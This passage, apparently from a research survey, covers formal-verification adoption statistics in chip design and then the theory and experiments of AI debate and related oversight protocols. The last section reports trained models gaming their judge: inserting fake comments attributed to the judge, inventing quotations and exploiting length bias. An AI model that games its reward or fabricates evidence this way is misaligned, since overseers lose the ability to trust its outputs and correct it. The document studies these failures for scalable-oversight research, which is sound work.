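| Apparently 2022 | 35% and 32% | Property checking and automatic checks, counted separately |

Siemens at first described the increase between 2007 and 2010 as "an amazing 53 percent". Its *Part 11* then explained that some respondents might have been reporting equivalence checking, which only compares two descriptions of the same circuit. The survey organisers reworded the question in 2012 and said the new results were not meaningfully comparable with the old ones.

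Adoption grew unevenly after 2012. Siemens (2016) reported that use of property checking had risen by 31% in two years, but Siemens (2019) found that use of verification techniques overall was levelling off. One reason was that the survey included more small designs, whose engineers often don't use advanced methods.

The 35% and 32% figures come from SemiWiki, a trade publication. Siemens' *Part 9* reports that property checking grew 4.2% a year from 2012 to 2022. At that rate, a share of 35% would rise to only 36.5% a year later. Property checking was considerably more common on designs with over 10 million gates.

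The results may overstate its use in the industry. Until 2022, the organisers recruited participants from industry lists that included members of Verification Academy, Siemens' training website, according to Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*. People who sign up for verification training probably know more about these methods than the average engineer. *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) gives a margin of error of three percentage points for that year's 1,492 participants, but this covers only chance variation, not sampling bias.

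Reported use of formal verification can also be minimal. Murphy (2024), in *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification*, estimates that ready-made checks account for about half of it. These checks look for standard faults, such as a circuit that gets permanently stuck, and engineers do not have to write any requirements for them. His estimate is hard to reconcile with a 35% share for property checking alone, unless respondents are still confusing the categories. He based the article on a discussion with the head of a company that sells formal verification services, and the company has an interest in showing that customers need more help.

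Redwine and Riddle count a technique as popular once 40% of its community uses it, and property checking had not reached that milestone among chip designers in 2022, 41 years after the founding papers on model checking. If the share kept growing at 4.2% a year, it would have passed 40% around the end of 2025. But Pfleeger argues that the milestone should count only people whose work suits the technique. If only the largest chips count, the share may have passed 40% years earlier. Intel's product team was using a related method in 2000, so the lag for the chip industry could be 19 years or more than 41, depending on whether it is measured to Intel's use or to the 40% milestone.

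The 2026 survey cannot simply extend the series, because in 2024 Siemens began recruiting through a company that supplies survey participants. Siemens's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), however, described that year's sample as a random selection from purchased industry lists. Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule* quotes the 2024 report's figure of about 5.8% annual growth in property checking. Any growth rate that spans the change in recruitment needs caution because it compares two different groups of people.

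The 2026 results show that chip engineers can adopt some tools quickly. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 604 people, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs, which are reprogrammable chips. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of them reported using AI for verification beyond the trial stage, but only 9.0% said that it was broadly integrated into their work. The most common uses were finding the causes of bugs and writing tests. An engineer can try AI on one of these tasks without first writing a formal specification, which probably explains much of why AI spread faster than methods that require one.

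Wider use of verification tools has not made chip projects more successful overall. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of custom-chip respondents had a first manufactured version ready for production, compared with 14.4% in 2024. The chips also became more complex and more dependent on software, so this decline does not mean the tools are ineffective.

### Obstacles in both fields

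A lack of skills comes up in almost every study. In *Software Engineering* (1979), Boehm estimated that software developers ignored the lessons of recent years about half the time, and listed poor education among the possible reasons. Redwine and Riddle considered training essential for a technique to spread. Brugger and colleagues still found in 2025 that the expertise needed for formal proofs was a barrier. Garavel and colleagues cite a survey of 31 people in aerospace in which education ranked among the top three barriers, along with software tools and the industrial environment. They also report that many universities are cutting back their formal methods courses.

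Poor usability makes the skills shortage worse. Cryptographers worry about programmers who misuse a library and customers who cannot manage their keys, while for verification engineers the problem is more with the proof tools. Automation saves them work, but when an automatic proof fails, it can be hard to find out why or to guide the tool towards a proof.

Incentives are a problem in both verification and cryptography, for different reasons. Intel's engineers found that the benefit of verification can be hard to show a manager. In cryptography, the people who would have to do the work may not be the ones who benefit. Fischer and colleagues also describe email users with incompatible interests. Some companies are legally required to be able to read their employees' messages, but privacy campaigners would regard this as a back door.

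Cryptography and verification probably differ most in how much agreement they require. Two people can exchange encrypted messages only if their software follows the same standard, so a missing standard can block everyone. A chip company can start using a model checker without asking its competitors or customers, but it needs a precise requirement for each design and has to update its proofs when the design changes. Cryptographers, by contrast, can put a method into a shared library once for thousands of products to use.

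Pfleeger cites research that found techniques spread most effectively when their developers dealt directly with the people who would use them. She also describes a 1995 study by Marvin Zelkowitz, who gave people inside and outside NASA a list of 200 technologies and asked which five had affected their work most. Workstations and personal computers came first in the 44 replies. Formal verification was not among the 11 most common answers.

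### Techniques that never arrived

Most participants in these studies had stayed in their fields. Of Brugger and colleagues' 30 interviewees, 17 helped develop the tools they used. Fischer and colleagues looked for cryptographers with past successes, and Garavel and colleagues chose prominent members of their own community. These groups are unlikely to include someone who tried a proof tool for a month and gave up. Interviewees may also misremember events, especially when explaining a success many years later. Brugger and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by asking about specific projects and about failures.

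Averages from historical studies also leave out the techniques that never reach practice. Suppose researchers publish ten techniques in the same year. Two reach practice after 15 years, one after 25, and seven never do. Only two of the ten are in use within 20 years, but the average lag for the three that reach practice is about 18 years, which could easily suggest that a new technique will probably be in use by then.

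Redwine and Riddle partly avoided this by including techniques that were not yet popular. A better study would start with promising papers from a single year and follow all of them, recording the lag for each technique still unused as at least the time elapsed so far. It would also record techniques that companies adopted and later dropped, such as Microsoft's model checker for drivers.

### When delay is useful

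Some of the lag is useful. Cryptographers usually want other experts to attack a new method before anyone depends on it, because an unbroken method is convincing only if capable people have tried to break it. In a 2020 review of cryptography competitions cited by Fischer and colleagues, Daniel Bernstein identified too little time for security analysis as one source of risk. Because researchers attacked the HAWK signature scheme before any production system depended on it, nobody had to replace it in a hurry.

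Earlier versions of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, went through a cycle in which the standards group released a design, researchers broke it, and the group patched it. For TLS 1.3, the group invited researchers to attack the design and fixed the problems they found before releasing it. In a history of the standard cited by Fischer and colleagues, Kenneth Paterson and Thyla van der Merwe suggest that requiring security proofs before release might have been even better.

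A delay before deployment helps only if someone uses the time to check the design. The flawed design behind Zcash, for example, was public for more than three years before anyone noticed the error. Waiting also means that people keep using older and possibly weaker methods.

Some organisations have adopted a technique before there was good evidence that it worked. Pfleeger gives the example of the British Ministry of Defence, which insisted on formal methods for safety-critical systems when there was little evidence of how much they helped. Adoption was quick because the ministry, as the customer, could demand it.

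## The theory of debate and related oversight protocols

Oversight protocols for AI are much younger than most of the techniques in these surveys, and researchers are still revising the theory from month to month. The best-known protocol is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot judge directly.

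In debate, two AI systems, which can be copies of the same model, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. After training, the developer can use the opening answers without holding the debates.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins.

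The debaters follow a single line of argument rather than listing everything in favour of each place, and a debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had switched to Hawaii, she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best choice. The judge therefore hears only the disputed points, however many other arguments exist. Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether that is true in a given setting.

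### What a weak judge can decide

Counting primes shows how much a debate can settle. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six.

1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She claims four primes from 1 to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is false.
2. Bob disputes the second half. Alice claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16.
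3. Bob disputes 13 to 16. Alice claims one prime in 13 and 14, and one in 15 and 16.
4. Bob disputes 15 and 16. Alice claims that 15 is prime and 16 is not.
5. Bob disputes 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

If Alice's total is false, at least one of the parts is false, however she divides it. If her total is true, she can give true figures throughout, and Bob cannot win. Each halving adds one round, so a range of a billion numbers takes about 30 rounds. The judge only has to check some additions and test one number.

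The same halving works for any computation with limited memory. A machine with 100 bits of memory has at most 2¹⁰⁰ states, so it either finishes within 2¹⁰⁰ steps or repeats itself forever. Alice states what the memory contains at the end and at the halfway point, and Bob picks the half he disputes. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. If both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to a feasible (polynomial) amount of computation can therefore decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a feasible amount of memory.

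The difficulty is that Bob has to know which half is false. In the theorem he always knows, because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. The theorem's mathematics is older than its use in AI. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* traces the study of such contests to 1981 work by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer.

### Why human judgement breaks the earlier proofs

Like debate, interactive proofs cover PSPACE, and they need only one prover. But they cannot handle human judgement, because the sum-check protocol ends with the verifier evaluating a formula at a random point, and we have no such formula for human judgement.

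Suppose a contract has four clauses, numbered in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let J(x, y) be 1 if a lawyer considers the clause with digits x and y fair, and 0 otherwise. The prover claims that three clauses are fair, so the four values of J should add up to 3. The sum-check protocol, working modulo 97 as before, reduces this to a claim about J at a random point, say J(10, 5). Clause digits can only be 0 or 1, so no clause corresponds to that point and the lawyer has nothing to judge.

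The verifier could try to fill the gap with a polynomial. If only clause 11 is unfair, 1 − xy matches all four judgements, and its value at (10, 5) is −49, or 48 modulo 97. If all four clauses are fair, the polynomial is 1 everywhere. The verifier therefore needs all four judgements to calculate the value. With 20 binary digits and about a million clauses, the value at almost every random point depends on every judgement, so the verifier would save no work.

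SNARKs have a similar problem because their compilers turn every gate of a circuit into an equation, and nobody knows how to write a human judgment, such as a lawyer's opinion, as an equation.

A result relativises if it remains true when every party can consult the same oracle, which here is the lawyer. Researchers had shown by 1994 that neither IP = PSPACE nor the PCP theorem relativises. Debate's theorem does relativise, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to a real question, such as whether clause 11 is fair, which the judge can ask the lawyer. Chen and colleagues report that the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute considers relativisation essential for any interactive proof meant to help with AI safety. The requirement matters less when a program can do the checking, for example by running tests on code.

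Developers could avoid the problem by replacing the lawyer with a neural network that predicts her opinions. A network has a complete mathematical description, and FlashProve can already prove the output of a large one. But the proof would only show what the network predicted, and somebody would still have to find out whether the lawyer agreed.

### When one wrong answer is enough

In 2025 Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no protocol with a single prover can verify every computation that uses an oracle while consulting the oracle far less often than the computation does. Goldwasser and Kalai note in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) that this limit applies even if the verifier can question the prover and the prover has limited computing power.

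A cheating prover can run the program faithfully but change one of the oracle's answers, so that every other step is correct. If the conclusion depends on 10,000 answers and the verifier checks 100 of them at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the false one.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses drug discovery to illustrate the computation behind the proof. The prover claims that some molecule passes every test in a series. In the mathematical version, the test results are independent and random, so a verifier who skips even one test cannot use the others to rule out that the molecule failed it.

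The theorem rules out a method that works for every computation, but not methods that work for particular kinds of computation. Debate avoids this limit by adding an opponent who can point to the false answer. Later protocols differ mainly in what they assume about that opponent or about the computation.

### Writing out the whole argument

The original theory of debate, like the interactive proofs of 1990, placed no limit on how much computation an honest prover might need. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced a protocol in which the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

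*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the simplest version with an AI system that reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice writes out every step of the review. When a step calls for human judgement, such as whether a study has clear methodological flaws, she predicts what a person would say. Bob then points to one step he considers wrong. The judge checks only that step, asking a person at most one question, and Alice wins if the step is correct.

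For a review of T steps, each honest debater does work proportional to at most T log T. For a million steps, that is about 20 million operations, ignoring constant factors. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the review is. The debaters' own predictions take no human time, but they have to be good enough to win.

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so another version of the protocol has Alice predict the probability of a "yes". The debaters then use a random number they generate together to choose the answer. If Bob thinks the probability is wrong, the judge can estimate it by asking the question several times. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked their main theorem about this version in Lean, a proof checker.

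The main limitation is that Alice must produce an argument people could check in full, given enough time. An AI system may solve a problem in 1,000 steps using methods it learned in training, but need another 1,000 steps to justify each of those steps to a person. The full argument would then have a million steps, and for harder problems it could be far too long to write.

### Obfuscated arguments

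The obvious remedy is to expand only the step that Bob disputes. Alice writes the 1,000 short steps, Bob picks one, and Alice expands it into another 1,000. She writes 2,000 steps instead of a million.

*Avoiding Obfuscation* describes a similar debate about software. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value. The programmer traces the function, the reviewer disputes one call to a shared library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can settle the dispute by checking the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

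Debate works only if the reviewer can find the error in a flawed argument. In December 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which both debaters know that an argument contains a mistake but neither can find it.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number has factors but does not reveal them. Alice divides the range of possible factors into 100 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find it he would have to factor the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. If he guesses, he will probably choose an interval with no factor, and Alice will win.

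Alice can make this argument quickly, so a liar can win under the recursive protocol with little effort. The problem also came up in experiments with people.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, Alice breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true, but does not have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They break down that subclaim in the same way and continue until a person can judge what remains. Alice earns points for identifying errors in Bob's estimates and for agreeing with his initial estimate of the main claim.

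Suppose an argument needs all of its 100 subclaims to be true, but one is false and neither debater knows which. Bob forecasts that exactly one is false and gives each a 1% chance of being false. He therefore rejects the argument without naming the flaw. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, but Bob gave it a 99% chance of being true, so she gains very little.

However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many subclaims slightly. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims are unlikely to change the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to such errors.

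For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and the claim is that most did. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. For an argument that needs all 100 subclaims to be true, ρ is 100, and the same 1% error rate could make the conclusion wrong every time.

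Alice also has to know the answers to her own subclaims. If she has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. This makes the protocol less useful, but it doesn't help a liar get a false claim accepted.

The theorem limits how much more computation an honest Bob needs than Alice, but the limit grows very quickly with q, the number of subclaims at each level. It includes the factor q × 2^(3q), which is about 1,500 for three subclaims and 11 billion for ten. This is an upper bound, so a trained model might need far less computation. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over many questions.

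The first version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability did not support the proof. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and repaired it in the July 2026 version. No one is known to have relied on the protocol before they found the mistake, whereas people were already relying on Zcash when the flaw in its setup was found.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol. Alice states which of her subclaims are true, and Bob calculates the argument's sensitivity, ρ. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion. If the conclusion is false, he picks a false subclaim with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

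Suppose Alice's argument has three levels, each claim depends on a majority of 99 subclaims, and ρ is 4. Checking every claim at the bottom level would take 970,299 judgements. One run of the protocol takes one judgement and catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64. Running it 293 times raises that probability to over 99%.

This guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though the theorem does not prove that it will. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's.

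They also proved that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If human judgement is a black box and the questions at the bottom are all different, any reliable protocol has to consult it about ρ³ times for a three-level argument, and ρ times as many for each further level. This count includes Bob's predictions of human judgement. If each claim depends on all 99 of its subclaims, ρ is 99, and the protocol saves no work compared with checking everything.

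### How much of a debate the judge must read

A separate line of work measures how little of the written debate a judge needs to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) proved that, for every problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge must read can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the question's length.

Their method is similar to the 2023 protocol. Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit, and Bob points to one that is wrong. If the circuit has a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for the gate's two inputs and its output.

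The paper puts the practical result at around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however difficult the problem. As a general figure, this is too optimistic because the constant factor matters. If the circuit that judges the debate has a trillion gates, the same method takes 43 bits. This is still very few, but most of the bits only give a location and involve no human judgement. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

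### Spot checks on a single prover

In July 2026 Chen and colleagues found a way to do without the opponent for computations they call robust, meaning the output stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. The basic idea is to check answers at random.

Suppose a program reaches its conclusion from 10,000 human judgements, and the conclusion would stay the same if any 1% of them were wrong. An AI system predicts all 10,000 judgements, and a verifier picks predictions at random and asks a person the same questions. The AI system has to get more than 100 predictions wrong to reach a false conclusion, so if it does, each check has a probability below 0.99 of finding no error. The probability that 459 independent checks all find no error is then below 0.99⁴⁵⁹, which is just under 1%.

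The same 459 checks would be enough for ten million judgements, because the number of checks needed depends on the error rate, not on the number of judgements. If the conclusion held only when at most 0.1% of the judgements were wrong, the verifier would need 4,603 checks.

These checks are not enough by themselves, because the AI system also supplies the questions. It could submit 10,000 easy questions that have nothing to do with the task, answer them all correctly, and pass every check. The verifier cannot always prepare a list of the right questions, since later ones may depend on earlier answers. The full protocol therefore has three stages:

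1. The AI system commits to its whole list of questions and answers with a Merkle tree, so it cannot change the list later.
2. It proves that the program, if given those answers, would ask those questions and reach the claimed conclusion.
3. The verifier picks entries at random, the AI system reveals them, and a person answers the questions.

The proof in the second stage is a succinct argument of the kind Kilian designed in 1992. It can treat the human answers as ordinary data because later checks test whether they are right. The rest of the program can be written as equations, so the older theory applies to it. Chen and colleagues also describe a version that is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, but it needs more judgements when later questions depend on earlier answers.

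Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion should not depend on a single opinion. But some important tasks are not robust. The researchers mention companies and governments that lost millions because of misplaced commas in contracts and laws. If a contract with 10,000 clauses is acceptable only when every clause is, a cheating prover needs to lie about just one.

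Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That helps with honest mistakes, but it would not make this contract robust, because if three people judged each clause, the prover could hide a bad one by changing two answers out of 30,000. Doubly-efficient debate can handle the contract if Bob notices the bad clause.

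The other protocol needs only one question to the oracle, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. It could suit a database converted into that form. A person cannot answer questions at the random points the protocol uses, for the same reason the lawyer could not judge clause (10, 5).

### Secret checks and signed answers

Goldwasser and Kalai extended the spot-check method in November 2026 so that the AI system sends a single proof, which it can update as a conversation continues. The verifier needs a secret key to hide which answers it will check, because otherwise the prover could make sure those were right. They also proved that a public verifier with a short public key and no randomness in its checking needs more than a few questions. Because checking requires a secret key, the proof is less convenient than a SNARK, which anyone can check.

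This limitation disappears if the oracle signs its answers. For example, a laboratory could attach a digital signature to each test result. A prover cannot forge the signatures, so even a computation that depends on a single result is safe, and anyone can check the proof without contacting the laboratory.

Chiesa and colleagues show that signatures also help with privacy. For example, an employer may need to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights without seeing her medical records, which a doctor has to judge. Chiesa and colleagues proved that without signatures, no protocol, including debate, can keep the data private for every computation that relies on such judgments, even if the verifier can run for as long as the computation itself. If the judgments are signed, a proof that keeps the data private becomes possible.

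Signatures, however, require much more human work than the other protocols. In those protocols, an AI system can predict most of the human judgements, and people answer only the few that the judge checks. Nobody can sign a prediction on the doctor's behalf, so she would have to answer every question the program asks. Signed answers are therefore better suited to databases and laboratories, or to conclusions that many people need to check, than to training with scarce human judgement.

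### Objections to debate

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is honest. A weaker honest debater might miss a mistake that a stronger opponent hid. Training a model against a copy of itself gives both sides the same abilities, and the doubly-efficient protocol protects an honest debater even from a much stronger opponent. Neither answer is complete, because copies can share blind spots and the protocol's guarantee depends on an argument short enough to write out.

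Irving and colleagues expect honesty to emerge in debate because it wins, without assuming that any debater is honest by nature. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. A theorem by Li and colleagues supports this expectation for stable arguments, where honesty is the best strategy, but it does not show that training will find that strategy. The clearest advantage of a single-prover protocol is that it needs no honest opponent.

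Neither approach corrects a judge's systematic mistakes. Irving and colleagues already worried about belief bias, people's tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. They suggested using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, improving the instructions and training, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. If three judges each make independent mistakes 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but voting doesn't correct a prejudice that all three share.

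The later theorems treat the human answer as correct by definition. In the 459-check example, an AI system that accurately predicts a common human mistake will pass. At best, these protocols give the conclusion that people would have reached by answering every question themselves.

Irving and colleagues proposed rewarding a debater who successfully argues that a question is too hard for anyone to settle within the length of the debate. The judge would have to balance rewarding this argument against rewarding answers, because a debater who could always win with it would never have to answer anything.

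### Whether any of these is an affordable design

The table places the protocols on the scale of five dates.

| Protocol | Year | Main assumption | Human judgements | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 2018, with mathematics from 1981 | Debaters have unlimited computing power | Any feasible number | First theorem |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 2023 | Alice can write out the whole argument | A constant number | Affordable design, if the argument is short enough |
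| Prover-estimator debate | 2025, corrected in 2026 | The argument is stable and Alice can answer every subclaim | One per debate, over many debates | Theorem |
| Single-prover proof by Chen and colleagues | July 2026 | The computation is robust and follows a fixed program | Hundreds, if 1% of answers can be wrong | Affordable design for such programs |
| Debate by Li and colleagues | October 2026 | The same as for prover-estimator debate | Hundreds in the three-level example | Affordable design for stable arguments with few levels |

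The proof systems of 2007–2008 counted as computationally feasible designs, even though the prover's work grew much faster than the debaters' work does in the 2023 protocol. By the same standard, debate reached that stage in 2023, five years after Irving and colleagues proposed it and 42 years after the work its theorem builds on.

The single-prover protocol is also a good candidate because most of its parts already exist. Engineers have been building succinct arguments and Merkle trees for years, and asking a person 459 questions is practical for an important decision. The AI system would still have to prove that it ran its ordinary computation correctly, which still adds a lot of overhead for general programs.

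One objection is that these overheads are low only because the assumptions exclude the hardest tasks. A 2008 proof system could in principle handle any program, so later researchers only had to make it more efficient. Chen and colleagues' protocol needs someone to write a program in advance that specifies how human judgements lead to the conclusion, and nobody has such a program for deciding whether a research plan is wise. Prover-estimator debate is the weakest candidate, because its bound on Bob's work is already in the billions for ten subclaims.

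Doubly-efficient debate seems practical for arguments that an AI system can write out in full, and the single-prover protocol for robust decisions with a fixed procedure. Neither covers an argument that is too long to write out and depends on every step being right. Li and colleagues' lower bound means that better engineering will not be enough for those arguments. Researchers would need a debater who can recognise likely flaws without checking everything, or some knowledge of how people judge beyond what asking them questions can reveal.

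## Experiments with oversight protocols and their use by AI companies

The theorems about debate assume that the debaters play well and that the judge answers simple questions correctly. Experiments show how far real models and people fall short of these assumptions. Many experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and faces no opponent. If the experimenters assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time, a judge who always agrees with the consultant will be right 50% of the time.

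### Trials with a hidden text

In the early trials, the debaters could read a story, while the judge saw only a question with two possible answers and whatever the debaters quoted or said. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not make human judges significantly more accurate.

Researchers at New York University tried again in 2023 with stronger debaters. They hired half of the university's debate team, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024). Human judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy better after debates. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Weaker language models acting as judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges reached 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help.

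Hiding a story from the judge is a convenient way to limit what the judge knows, but a single quotation can settle many disputes about the story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate has less of an advantage when the judge can read the story too. Some of the early gains therefore probably came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. A 2024 Google DeepMind study also covered mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate still beat consultancy, but it did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone.

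The trials are also hard to compare with work on other oversight protocols. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that the experiments on debate do not generalise to other protocols, and proposes a common test for all protocols.

### Stronger models, with nothing hidden

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial with people. It involved 507 people and ten scientific topics that few of them would know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, whose advantage was greater knowledge of the subject rather than access to a secret text.

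Each participant chose between two statements, read one debate, and chose again. In the main test, the debate group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The consultancy group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The debate group happened to start lower, so it had more room to improve.

The final 57.6% is also not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and the margin of error for a group that small is about ten percentage points. The trial is good evidence that debate corrected some false beliefs, but it does not show that a person can judge reliably after reading one debate. Carro and colleagues add that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy on those, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

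When several people judged the same debate and the researchers combined their answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of language model judges. In panels made up of copies of one model, a judge that was the only one with the right answer abandoned it more often than a judge that was the only one with the wrong answer corrected it.

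With single AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Both models already answered most questions correctly on their own, so debate had few mistakes to correct and could lead them to abandon right answers.

Elasky and colleagues looked for a rule to predict when debate helps an AI judge, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a second copy of it said whether it agreed, and a weaker model, which could see the whole problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a consultancy, in which the model defended its own answer. The table gives the share of problems each model could solve alone and the change in the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

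| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

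Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objection itself. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at judging solutions, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said without checking it. The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain the results, because the second pair had a wider gap than the first but gained nothing.

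Where debate worked, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. The critic could give the judge something concrete to check, such as an input on which the program failed. Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The rule is a reasonable hypothesis, but it is based on only five pairs and needs more testing. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, so the experiment resembles a second opinion more than the contest in the original theory.

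### Training models to debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but the trials above mostly used models that had not been trained to debate. Training is a harder test, because a model rewarded for persuading a judge may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic (2023) described early work on training debaters by self-play, in which a model debates copies of itself before a specially trained judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports similar training, using questions about stories the judge could not read. The judge became more accurate as the debaters improved, but not as consultants did.

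The clearest test on a more capable model comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. In the ordinary version, the model, called Alice, wrote a solution and the judge decided whether to reward it. In the debate version, Bob, the same model with different instructions, wrote a short critique before the judge decided. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured Alice, she received 0.75 points and Bob received 0.25.

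Neither the judge nor the training process had the correct answers. The researchers kept those for measuring the results.

Without a critic, Alice soon learned to cheat by adding fake comments to her solutions, attributed to the judge or to Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained these comments. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

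With Bob in place, Alice did not develop this habit. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, a small gain over the 72.6% reached without a critic. Training a model directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak. On tasks without an answer key, a developer could not see when accuracy had started to fall, and so would not know when to stop training.

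In preliminary debates without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this, but they also prevented Bob from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate will probably exploit the judge by default unless the rules prevent it.

Bob's instructions in most runs were to confirm correct solutions. But his reward depended on defeating Alice, so he stopped confirming them and quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply made the judge more accurate again, though she used capital letters and made accusations in her replies.

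The researchers also trained Bob with access to the correct answers, rewarding him whenever the judge reached the right verdict, but he learned slowly. When they rewarded him for classifying the solutions himself, he became fairly good at it, so he could recognise the truth but had trouble convincing the judge. This matters because debate is supposed to make the truth easier to defend.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice ended up about as accurate as usual. But an instruction is easy to unlearn, and the researchers left the harder case of a model that has already learned to mislead for later work.

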